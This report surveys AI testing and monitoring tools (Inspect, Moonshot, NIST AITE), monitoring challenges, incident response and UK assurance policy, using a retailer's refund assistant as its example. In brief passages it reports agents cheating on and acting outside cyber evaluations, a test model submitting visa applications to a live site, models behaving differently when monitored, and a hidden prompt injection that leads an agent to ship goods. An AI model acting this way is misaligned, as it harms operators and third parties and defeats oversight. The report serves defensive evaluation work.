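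The scorer then compares the answer with the target. A simple text match would accept any reply containing "3 December", even if it also included a made-up extension for loyalty-card holders. For this question, the retailer would do better to have a language model or a person judge the answer.

Inspect saves a log of the run, which the team can open in a web browser to see overall results and individual answers. If the assistant gave the wrong date, the team might find in the log that it had searched for the wrong order. Logs of long agent runs are hard to read, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) has also released Inspect Scout and Transect to help evaluators analyse them. Analysing logs is worthwhile because AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026.

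Two teams could run the same test in Inspect on the same model and publish different results if they let the agent use different amounts of computing power. Evaluators usually cap the amount an agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability.

### Ready-made evaluations and the Engineering Playbook

A companion project, AISI's *Inspect Evals*, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. They cover coding, reasoning, general knowledge, work with images, agent tasks and behaviour. One tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. A user can run any of them on any model with one command, which saves a specialist days of programming. The retailer could use the collection to shortlist models, but none of the evaluations covers its returns policy.

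A collection of this size needs constant upkeep. AISI founded it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and outside contributors supplied many of the tests. Eight months later, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) discussed the challenges of maintaining it. A London non-profit now maintains the collection. According to the November 2026 release notes, Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), only people the non-profit has approved in advance can contribute code. Anyone else can report a faulty evaluation and upload logs that show the problem.

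The restriction is sensible, because a careless change to a popular test could alter the scores of everyone who uses it. It also means a company with an urgent correction must wait for the maintainers or fix its own copy. Either way, the company should record which version it ran.

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods that support a test. AISI had found that most of this work is undocumented and that every serious evaluation team builds it from scratch. The Playbook has five layers, and a small deployer would need little from most of them.

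| Layer | What it covers | What the retailer might need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect, for building tests that others can repeat | The 400 conversations and a connection to the whole assistant |
| Isolate | Sandboxes that match the risk of the test | A copy of the order database, with no internet access |
| Connect | A layer between researchers and model providers that allows audits and controls costs | A separate account for testing, with a spending limit |
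| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power | A laptop |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale capacity for hosting the largest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download | Nothing, because it rents its model |

AISI says that researchers can adopt single components, and that organisations can use all five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". The full plan mostly suits other governments and large testing firms. AISI (2026) says that members of the Network saw the Playbook at their July meeting in Seoul.

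### Moonshot

Singapore's Moonshot, from IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation, is geared more towards testing finished products. A company connects it to an application, configures the tests and starts them with a single command. The tests include benchmarks and red-teaming with software-generated hostile prompts.

IMDA designed the current version to run tests automatically whenever a company's programmers deploy a new model or an update. The company can also schedule tests. The retailer would need to do this because its supplier can change the rented model between the retailer's own releases.

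The first batch of tests is for applications that answer questions, and it covers four of the Starter Kit's five risks. It omits bias in decisions, which IMDA considers too dependent on context for a general benchmark. IMDA takes the same view of data leakage, since a public benchmark cannot include the customer records that a particular product can access. The retailer could begin with Moonshot's general tests for leaks, but it would have to add invented customers to its database and check whether the assistant reveals their addresses.

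In January 2026, IMDA listed benchmarks on Singapore's law and general facts as still in development, while Moonshot already included a benchmark on content that is harmful or illegal in Western countries.

An earlier version, which AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) page describes as a beta, has a web interface and produces reports with interactive charts. The current version writes its results to data files, from which a company can generate a summary report with Singapore's AI Verify framework. Programmers will probably prefer this, but a manager who wants to click through a test may not. For audit and compliance staff, IMDA supplies a separate application, Process Checks, which assesses a company's practices against 11 governance principles. Someone could complete it without asking the assistant any questions, so its report is not evidence that the assistant's answers are correct.

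### NIST's test service

An organisation that uses Inspect or Moonshot runs the test itself and sees the questions, whereas NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme keeps its test questions from developers. The programme's July 2026 road map describes a closed testing environment in which NIST scores models on unpublished data (NIST, 2026). This reduces the risk of contamination and puts into practice the Canadian suggestion that impartial bodies hold private questions.

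Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider submits an original dataset that others cannot access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how well leading models perform. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with other models on the same data. The model must work with NIST's technical interface, and participants must accept an evaluation plan and a participation agreement.

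NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. It publishes the results, including the model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. Developers worried about an embarrassingly low score may not submit their models, so the leaderboard could make the field look better than it is.

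NIST launched AITE with three tests and results from a single model, and it plans to expand in four phases:

1. It accepts a very limited number of further tests and models while it practises working with outsiders.
2. It accepts a small number and broadens the kinds of task and subject.
3. It accepts a large number and concentrates on scale.
4. It continues to grow and adapts the programme to new needs.

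The phases have no dates, because their timing depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. In the early phases, NIST selects datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects them to have. It takes models on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and full automation.

The first three tasks, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, all involve image analysis by models that handle both pictures and text, according to NIST's announcement. NIST warns that results on so few datasets should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible with many more. It adds that a result is not an endorsement. Even if a supplier's model came top in a NIST test, the retailer would know almost nothing about how well it handles refunds.

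Even if the test data is kept secret, a developer could submit 30 versions of a model and advertise the best score, which would be partly due to luck. The same is true of the best score found by tuning prompts.

The retailer could in principle become a data provider and offer its 400 conversations. NIST would then measure models on them, but the assistant's filters, search tool and instructions would still need a separate test. A hospital group or industry association with thousands of unpublished cases marked by experts would have more to gain, because all its members could use the comparison.

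### Who uses the software

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, is the best-documented user of Inspect outside government. After trying Inspect for three months, it gave up its own testing framework and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. AISI quotes Apollo as saying that Inspect had features, in particular secure sandboxes for agents, that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, a non-profit that also evaluates advanced models, contributes code to Inspect and has built its own cloud testing platform on it.

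AISI also helped NIST's centre, then called CAISI, adopt the sandboxes. Anthropic built Petri, a framework for testing how models behave, as an extension to Inspect. AISI lists another extension by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for running evaluations on Hugging Face's computers. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code.

Apollo's decision is good evidence of Inspect's quality, since a specialist rarely abandons its own working software without a reason. But the account comes from AISI, which naturally chooses successes to report, and all the users it names build or test AI professionally. AISI does not name any shop, hospital or council that used Inspect to check a product it had bought.

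Moonshot is intended for a broader audience. The OECD's catalogue entry *Project Moonshot* lists compliance teams and the owners of AI systems alongside developers. There is less evidence of actual use. In February 2026, the earlier version's code page had 308 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and programmers had made 59 copies of the code. A company can use the software without adding to either count, so these numbers are a poor measure of how many do.

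### What an ordinary deployer would still need

Computing power is seldom the obstacle for a company that rents its model, because the model runs on the supplier's machines. Generality Labs recommends 100 GB of free disk space for running the whole Inspect Evals collection. Most of the evaluations need only 0.5 GB of free memory, although a few need up to 32 GB, so a good laptop can handle a large part of the collection. The company pays the supplier for each answer, and pays again for each answer that a judge model marks.

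The people needed to run the tests are harder to find. Inspect requires someone who can program in Python, connect the assistant and set up a copy of the order database. Moonshot requires less programming, but an engineer still has to install and configure it. Neither tool includes the returns policy, so an experienced customer-service employee has to write the correct answers and decide what counts as an invented rule. Someone also has to calculate the margin of error and report the result to the head of customer service.

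The retailer's software might finish 400 conversations in an hour or two. If a person takes three minutes to read each transcript, reading them all takes 20 hours. Repeating this for four model updates a year would take 80 hours. A judge model could reduce the reading, but staff would first have to check its marks against their own. Free software removes the cost of building a testing program, but staff time is probably the larger expense for a retailer.

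A small company could hire an outside tester to do most of this, but the company would still have to supply the policy and the typical enquiries, and decide how many errors it can accept.

### When a test causes harm

In August 2026 AISI reported that agents under test had acted outside their task during a cyber evaluation. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and revised its procedures with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most evaluation work. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its tests and the environments they run in. It called this the first phase and said there was more to do.

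AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Realism makes a test's results more likely to hold outside the test, but it also gives an agent more ways to affect the outside world. AISI already knew of this danger, having published its advice on sandboxes and network access a year earlier. An organisation that installs the same sandboxes therefore still needs a named person to decide, for each test, what the agents may reach and whether the extra realism is worth the risk.

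A team can use logs to find out what went wrong after a test run ends, but it needs live monitoring to stop a run in time. That requires an alarm or an observer, and someone on duty with the authority to end the test immediately. Organisations therefore have to either pay for a night shift or avoid running tests overnight.

The pause lasted at least four weeks, a considerable disruption for an institute whose main work is testing. AISI deserves credit for accepting the disruption and publishing its account, particularly as it says several other organisations in the field had incidents of their own. So far, outsiders have only AISI's word that the new controls are adequate.

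Australia's government followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance for organisations that test the cyber abilities of models and agents. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, limiting its permissions, issuing passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompt instructions or the model's built-in safeguards.

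The retailer's test is far less dangerous, but the retailer could follow parts of this advice with very little effort. The assistant's test account should be unable to send money or email real customers, regardless of the assistant's instructions. Before the first run, the person in charge should also practise switching the assistant off.

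## Monitoring a system after deployment

A test before launch measures a system at one moment, with questions the testers chose. After launch, customers ask about things the testers did not think of, the shop changes its returns policy, and the supplier updates the model. Because the model's answers also vary by chance, 400 test conversations cannot contain every answer it might give. Security testing has the same problem, and in June NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

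### The evidence behind NIST AI 800-4

The main official text on the subject is NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), released on 9 March 2026. It catalogues difficulties and does not give instructions for monitoring. The team began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, with suggestions from three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal officials, one for 26 invited outsiders and one for 157 participants in NIST's AI consortium. (These add up to 216, although NIST gives a total of more than 250.) Participants came from more than ten federal agencies and included about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers, which by then numbered 87.

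This is a reasonable way to find out what experts worry about and give those worries common names. It cannot show how many organisations have each problem, or whether any method of monitoring works, because the team did not measure any deployed systems. The mix of participants also matters. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, and some chose several roles. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The team stopped adding papers in June 2025, before most of today's agents existed.

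### Six things to monitor

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which overlap in places.

Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still does its job. The retailer's signal is the share of conversations in which the assistant invents a refund policy. The main obstacle to calculating this share is that someone has to know the right answers. Testers write them in advance, but in live use the right answers often arrive late, cost money or do not exist. A company without them can watch for drift, a change in the data the system receives, such as a sudden rise in questions about gift cards. But drift only shows that the questions have changed, and the assistant's answers may still be correct.

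Operational monitoring covers response times, outages and running costs. A common measure of response time is the time within which 95% of answers arrive. Companies have tracked such figures for ordinary software for years, but the parts of an AI product often keep separate logs. If a retailer's AI assistant takes 20 seconds to reply, it may therefore be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the supplier's model, the retailer's search tool or the order database. The bill for the model omits indirect costs, such as the wages of staff who correct its mistakes.

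NIST's human factors category includes how people use and understand a system. The retailer could count the customers who ask the assistant about a refund and then contact staff about it within a week, which suggests that the assistant's answer did not help or that they did not believe it. Finding out why is harder, because workshop participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and the unhappy ones to answer, and the retailer cannot tell from a conversation log what the customer was trying to achieve. Customers may also stop checking the written policy as they learn to trust the assistant, and the same error would then do more harm than at launch.

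The assistant should never try to open an order that belongs to someone other than the customer it is talking to, so the retailer can monitor security by logging every such attempt. NIST identifies deception as the main obstacle to this kind of monitoring, since a model might behave well when it detects monitoring and differently when it does not. This is unlikely to be a problem for a retailer, and the order check would work anyway because it records what the assistant did in the database, regardless of what it told the customer.

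Compliance monitoring checks whether the system complies with laws, standards and contracts. One signal is the number of conversations the company has kept longer than its privacy notice allows. Much of the difficulty is knowing what to check, because rules differ between countries and keep changing. Participants also said that many organisations do not look for breaches of their own terms of service.

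The last category is large-scale impacts, which are effects on many people over time. The retailer could compare the assistant's error rates for customers who do and do not write fluent English. Measuring impacts beyond a single company is very difficult. A harm spread over thousands of people may be impossible to see in any single case, and there is no agreed measure of how much a system benefits well-being. Open-weight models make this harder because no single company can see how people use them and the developer cannot take them back.

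Operations and compliance took up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the literature than the other categories. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, but the choice of participants and papers could also explain the difference. A low count does not prove neglect either. Companies may say little about uptime, for example, because they already have good tools for measuring it.

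### Obstacles common to every category

Organisations have few trusted methods for monitoring any of these things. Participants asked for standards, vetted tools, and guidance on what to do when a measurement looks wrong. Standard tools are hard to build because the right measure depends on the use. For example, software that checks a hospital's summaries will not count the refund rules that a customer service assistant invents. Monitoring also means reading private conversations. Removing order numbers and dates protects customers' privacy, but a reviewer may then be unable to tell whether the assistant gave the right deadline.

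A retailer using a supplier's AI model cannot see inside it, and the supplier does not learn what happened to the retailer's customers. Sharing logs would help both companies, but the logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent, and suppliers often promise confidentiality to business customers. Some employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employer's monitoring will miss.

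Another barrier is that suppliers release features faster than deployers can write checks for them. Participants also worried that human review could not keep up with growing numbers of users. This growth matters less for estimating a failure rate than for catching individual failures. If the retailer's traffic doubled, a random sample of 200 conversations would give almost the same margin of error as before, but reviewers would miss about twice as many failures.

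Incentives and costs may be the hardest obstacles to remove. Suppliers have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and a company that finds a fault has reasons not to disclose it. Qualified staff are scarce, and long agent tasks are expensive to review. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve even a low-risk study of how people use a system. NIST also does not specify who should monitor systems or how often, so each company has to decide for itself.

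### A survey of 91 practitioners

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the figures that NIST's workshops could not. It reports a survey of 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine-learning systems, a broader category than general-purpose AI. Of these, 77% said they monitor systems in use: 47% with automated tools, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. For generative AI, participants often resorted to manual checks because suitable tools were hard to find.

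The 77% figure is probably too high for companies in general. The researchers recruited many participants by messaging professionals on LinkedIn and the rest through a paid panel. More than a third of participants lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. Naveed and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. Both results could be true, because someone who monitors one model out of five would still count among the 77%.

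Finding and fixing a fault took less than a day for 16% of the participants, one or two days for 44%, and three days or more for about 40%. These figures cover only faults that someone noticed.

The survey, like the NIST workshops, found that monitoring takes a lot of effort. About a third of participants described their difficulties, and the most common themes were extra work (40%) and complicated set-up (31%), which included choosing the level at which a tool raises an alarm. Several mentioned alert fatigue, when people stop paying attention after too many false alarms.

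NIST and the survey emphasise different problems. NIST describes a lack of correct answers as a notable barrier, but problems with data made up only 8% of the difficulties in the survey. Slow responses were the survey's second most common fault, at 25%, behind poor model performance at 38%, whereas operations received relatively little attention in NIST's workshops. People who run systems every day may worry more about outages than people who attend workshops on monitoring.

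### The retailer's alarm rule

Each week, the retailer's staff can read 200 randomly chosen conversations and count those in which the assistant invented a refund policy. The head of customer service can treat a count of eight or more as an alarm. The sample has to be random because relying on complaints would miss customers who believe a false answer and give up.

In the test before launch, the assistant invented a policy in 1.5% of conversations, or an average of three in 200. Eight failures in 200 would be 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.0–7.7%. Eight is the lowest count that puts the whole interval above the 2% limit in the retailer's risk register, so an alarm at eight is fairly good evidence that the assistant has exceeded the limit.

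To see how often the rule will be wrong, the retailer can use the Poisson approximation, which suits counts of rare and independent events:

chance of exactly k failures = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the expected number of failures, or the sample size multiplied by the failure rate. The chance of an alarm is 1 minus the combined chance of zero to seven failures. With a stable rate of 1.5%, m is 3 and the weekly chance of a false alarm is 1.2%, or one in about 84 weeks. If the rate rises to 4%, m is 8 and the chance of catching the rise in a given week is about 55%, so the alarm comes, on average, at about the second weekly review.

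Other rules make different compromises. The reading times in the table assume three minutes per conversation.

| Conversations read each week | Failures that raise the alarm | False alarms at a stable 1.5% | Chance of catching a rise to 4% in a given week | Average number of weekly reviews until the alarm | Reading time a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | One in 54 weeks | 37% | 2.7 | 5 hours |
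| 200 | 6 | One in 12 weeks | 81% | 1.2 | 10 hours |
| 200 | 8 | One in 84 weeks | 55% | 1.8 | 10 hours |
| 200 | 10 | One in about 900 weeks | 28% | 3.5 | 10 hours |
| 400 | 13 | One in 113 weeks | 81% | 1.2 | 20 hours |

Doubling the sample to 400 shortens the average delay before an alarm by about 0.6 weeks. When the failure rate rises from 1.5% to 4%, the assistant invents about 115 more policies a week, which costs roughly £3,500 extra, so the faster alarm saves about £2,000 per rise. The extra reading takes 520 hours a year, or £10,400 if an hour of staff time costs £20. On these figures, the larger sample pays for itself only if the failure rate jumps about five times a year. Like the risk register, the calculation leaves out the harm to customers.

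Lowering the alarm level to six gives the same speed without the extra reading, but causes about four false alarms a year. These would be expensive if staff had to take over all refund conversations each time, and could lead to the alert fatigue that practitioners describe. A sensible compromise is to read another 200 conversations when the count is six or seven and keep the full response for eight. At a stable 1.5%, this would add about 40 hours of reading a year.

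The rule is much less likely to detect a small rise. If the failure rate goes from 1.5% to 2.5%, which is above the register's limit, the alarm has only a 13% chance of sounding in a given week and a 44% chance over four weeks. The retailer can improve on this by also adding up the failures in each block of four weeks and acting on 19 or more in 800 conversations. That check would detect a rise to 2.5% about 62% of the time, with slightly fewer false alarms than the weekly rule. Frequent alarms soon after launch might also mean that the rate was never as low as 1.5% and the original test underestimated it by chance. After 15 weeks, staff will have read about 3,000 conversations, roughly the number the retailer would have needed before launch to show that the rate was below its limit.

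Rare failures and sudden failures need other checks. If the assistant showed a customer someone else's address in one conversation out of 10,000, this would happen twice a month, but the reviewers would see a case only about once a year. The retailer would find the problem much sooner from a log of wrongly opened orders. A sudden failure, such as the assistant quoting an outdated returns policy, could mislead hundreds of customers before the weekly review, so the retailer should rerun its test conversations whenever the policy or the model changes.

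A language model could read all of the roughly 4,600 conversations a week and flag suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the good conversations and caught every bad one, staff would have about 160 to check, 69 of them real failures. Checking them would take eight hours, slightly less than the random review, and staff could then contact the customers affected. As in testing, people would also have to check a random sample of the conversations the model did not flag.

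### What happens after an alarm

Monitoring is useful only if someone knows how to respond when it detects a problem. Many companies have rehearsed their response to ransomware or stolen passwords, but not many have updated their plans for AI, according to Hengesbaugh (2026) in *Thought for the week*. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on such incidents, cites no survey figures for this. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) distinguish attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. Existing security plans cover much of the first group. An AI system that invents a refund policy is an example of the second, and a security team that looks only for intruders will not treat it as an incident.

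The most detailed official advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and two American security agencies, NSA and CISA. It has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. It concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. If a shop's agent made a false statement about refunds, that would hardly qualify, though an unauthorised payment might. The five stages are still suitable for a shop to follow.

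Suppose the retailer's staff find nine failures in a week's sample of 200 conversations, and seven of them quote a 45-day return period from last year's policy. The head of customer service needs criteria, agreed beforehand, for judging how serious this is, and authority to act without waiting for a meeting. Staff save the conversations and the passages the search tool retrieved, and record the model version, because a later attempt to reproduce the fault may give a different answer. They then remove the old document and take over refund conversations. From the sample, staff can estimate that about 200 customers received a false answer that week, and they can find most of them by searching for "45 days".

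The assistant must pass the new test set out in the register before it handles refunds again. The retailer also records who loaded the wrong file and how to prevent a repeat. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and attention to near misses, which are events that could easily have become incidents. A near miss at the retailer might be someone noticing an old policy and deleting it before any customer asked about it.

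When a single document is causing an AI assistant's fault, removing that document is much better than shutting down the whole assistant. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), uses two criteria to assess an organisation's ability to do this: observability, or how well it can see what its system is doing, and controllability, or how precisely it can stop the faulty part. A company that can stop its system but cannot see the cause of a fault tends to shut down more than it needs to.

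One of the Japanese institute's invented scenarios shows how suppliers complicate monitoring. A company's AI agent reads an outside report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods without authorisation. The developer says the model is normal, the provider mentions an unexpected command, and the company never learns the cause. In the improved version, detailed logs reveal the instruction and the system blocks the shipment automatically. This version relies partly on AI to diagnose incidents and choose the response, and practical guides are still to come. In the meantime, a company can ask for simpler terms in its contract, such as a named contact at the supplier and a deadline for handing over logs.

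NIST (2025) revised its incident-response recommendations for cybersecurity in April 2025 and now plans to update them for AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people. It lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as one of the matters that still need work.

### What official reporting schemes ask for

Recent American demands for incident reports apply to developers. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force responded by telling developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage quickly. It also put a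 senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA released the next day also ask organisations to work with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly, but these steps are voluntary. The EU already legally requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that incident reporting schemes for the leading developers leave out too much. It cites research at the University of Toronto showing that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A scheme that relies on reports from large developers could miss such an attack, because they might never see it.

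The OECD has proposed a broader format for reporting AI incidents, which countries could adopt for voluntary or compulsory schemes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) compared four existing resources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and reduced 88 possible criteria to 29, of which seven are mandatory. The criteria include the date, a description of the event, the severity of the harm, the people affected and the task the system was performing. An "incident" has led to harm, while a "hazard" could plausibly do so.

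The OECD's definition of harm covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and certain other legal rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Revealing a customer's address to a stranger fits this definition more clearly, as a violation of her privacy, than inventing a return period, which probably falls outside it unless a customer's lost £30 counts as damage to property. The most frequent failures of ordinary products may therefore never reach an official database. The OECD's monitor has drawn its cases from news reports, so failures that the press does not cover are even less likely to appear, although the OECD planned to accept submissions from outsiders.

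The design of a reporting scheme also affects who will use it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven features that distinguish schemes, including whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter can remain anonymous and what happens after a report. These features matter because companies have little to gain from publicising their own mistakes. A scheme that accepts near misses and protects the reporter's identity would probably receive more reports of faults, but outsiders would find it harder to check them or compare suppliers.

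Until a suitable scheme exists, the retailer could use the OECD's criteria for its own incident log. This would take a few minutes per case and make it easier to spot the same fault recurring after a model update. The retailer could also send its supplier the cases the model seems to have caused, with customers' details removed. The supplier may have received similar cases from other shops, each of which thought the fault was its own.

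## Purchasing rules, outside assurance and legal duties

A company that ignores the free help described so far saves staff time and usually faces no penalty. Governments can change this by asking suppliers for evidence before buying from them, making outside testers easier to trust, or writing duties into law.

### Government as a customer

A supplier that would otherwise ignore a voluntary framework may follow it to win a large contract. A government can ask for this without passing a new law, and suppliers can reuse the evidence they gather for one buyer with others.

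In 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. According to NIST, the agreement will help evaluate AI during purchasing for USAi, a GSA platform where federal staff can try out and use models from several companies. If 20 agencies want the same model, one set of tests by specialists costs much less than 20 sets by beginners, and the results are probably better.

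Such tests are not enough on their own. CAISSI specialises in cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but an agency that wants a model to answer questions about pensions mostly needs to know whether the answers are right. To find out, it would have to test its own application, as the retailer does. Developers also have little reason to improve their models if purchasing staff are free to buy them despite poor results.

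AI Management Essentials is the British government's self-assessment questionnaire for smaller firms. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government intends to build it into procurement policy "in the medium term", to encourage private companies to adopt assurance techniques and standards.

A firm has more reason to exaggerate in a questionnaire about itself when a contract depends on the answers, so the buyer needs some way to check them. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government already requires of suppliers for some contracts, deals with the same problem by offering two certificates. The basic one relies on the firm's own answers, and a more expensive one adds a technical check by an outside assessor. A government could do the same with AI and ask for the outside check only where a failure would be serious. A small firm selling a tool that tidies up meeting notes,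 for example, would not need one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading developers. It recommends that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, and it too would set the strongest requirements for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. It also recommends that governments require these developers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer would then have its own reason to examine a developer's safeguards, because it would have to pay if they failed.

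Private buyers can ask for evidence too. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, calls purchasing one of the most consequential points of control, since most organisations buy AI rather than build it. It says that purchasing teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, and that investors and insurers are also asking about assurance. It gives no figures for how common this is, and some of techUK's members sell assurance.

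A single retailer has much less bargaining power than a government. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the British Parliament, concludes that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems. Deployers often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks or prevent harm. If the retailer's supplier refuses to cover losses from refund policies that its system invents, the retailer can accept the terms or look for another supplier, whose terms may be no better. If a government negotiated fairer terms and published them, smaller buyers could at least copy them.

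### Britain's plan for outside assurance

An organisation without its own testers can hire some, but it then has to judge how good they are. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how ministers hope to make that easier. It counts 524 companies in the British assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and had an economic value of £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent testers and auditors are a fairly small part of this market. The government thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, but that would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

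Customers currently have little basis for judging AI assurance. Some certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, issues them, and their quality is hard to establish. The tools may be poor as well. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The "may" and "could" make this a weak statistic, but even half that rate would be a problem for customers who cannot tell which tools are faulty.

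Assessors also struggle to get information. A deep assessment may require the training data, the model's internal parameters and records of every change, while a light one needs only documents about how the company manages the system. Companies worry about trade secrets, and some fear handing over too much because they do not know what an assessor needs. The retailer could give a tester its instructions to the assistant, its returns policy and conversation logs, but not the training data or the parameters. An in-depth assessment of the assistant would therefore also need the supplier's cooperation.

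The government suggests guidelines on what assessors and the organisations they assess should expect to share. It also suggests secure computing environments where an assessor can examine a system without taking confidential material away. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such environments for evaluations.

To improve quality, the government considered three routes.

| Route | What someone checks | Attraction | Difficulty |
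|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The skills of the individual assessor | Customers can see who has the right qualifications | Nobody has yet agreed which skills an assessor needs |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Different firms provide a more consistent service | It is slow and expensive, and methods are still changing |
| Accreditation | The competence and impartiality of the assurance firm | Firms gain a mark of credibility that may help them abroad | Few suitable standards exist |

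It chose to begin with people and postpone process certification, for persuasive reasons. In cybersecurity, certification under the international Common Criteria scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A certificate also fixes a method at one moment and may give the impression that experts agree when they do not. A firm that had certified its method in January 2026 would have had much to reconsider by December, after NIST and the Network issued new guidance during the year.

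UKAS could have a larger role later. It checks whether the bodies that test, inspect or certify others are competent and impartial, but does not inspect AI products itself. When the government published the roadmap, UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. If the retailer's supplier held a certificate from a UKAS-accredited body, the retailer could be more confident that the audit was competent, but the certificate would cover only the management system. The government's plan did not include certifying AI products.

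A consortium chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, launched in June 2026 to build the new profession. In its first year it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills different jobs require, and list the information assessors need from clients. A certification scheme would follow, probably starting with AI auditors. TechUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, says customers want assurance but there is not yet a profession that can provide it credibly. A company that needs a tester this winter therefore has to judge candidates itself, using examples of their earlier work.

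The government is also putting £11 million into an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications planned for spring 2026. That is about 20 times what it spent on an earlier competition for ways to audit bias, but only about 1% of the market's annual value. The money is mainly for new ways of finding and reducing the risks of highly capable systems, where the government thinks commercial incentives are weak. This is a sensible use of a small public fund, though most of the resulting tools will probably suit developers and specialist testers better than shops.

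### A wider remit for AISI

AISI has more testing expertise than any other British public body, but the roadmap describes its scope as the security risks of advanced AI and the evaluations developers carry out. It does not cover assurance for everyone who builds or uses AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose widening this scope. They argue AISI could turn Inspect into the industry's standard testing software, which would lower costs for new assurance firms and let their staff train on the same tools. It could also help write the requirements for assurance in government purchasing, especially for critical infrastructure, where they think Britain will want domestic firms to do the testing. UKAS would then approve the firms that met those requirements, giving buyers a list to choose from.

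The proposal has the advantage of using work AISI has already done. It would also give the institute a role that does not depend on early access to American models, which it briefly lost in the autumn. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to choose to change the mandate, and they warn against overstretching the technical staff.

That warning deserves a lot of weight. Spending one specialist's week on each of the 524 companies in the market would take about 11 person-years, or roughly a tenth of AISI's technical staff for a year, and that doesn't include examining any products. The same staff test the most dangerous capabilities, and in August they had to pause the riskiest of those tests to make them safer. Skill at testing whether a model can attack a network is also only partly useful for judging a hospital's AI-generated summaries or a shop's AI-generated answers about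 refunds.

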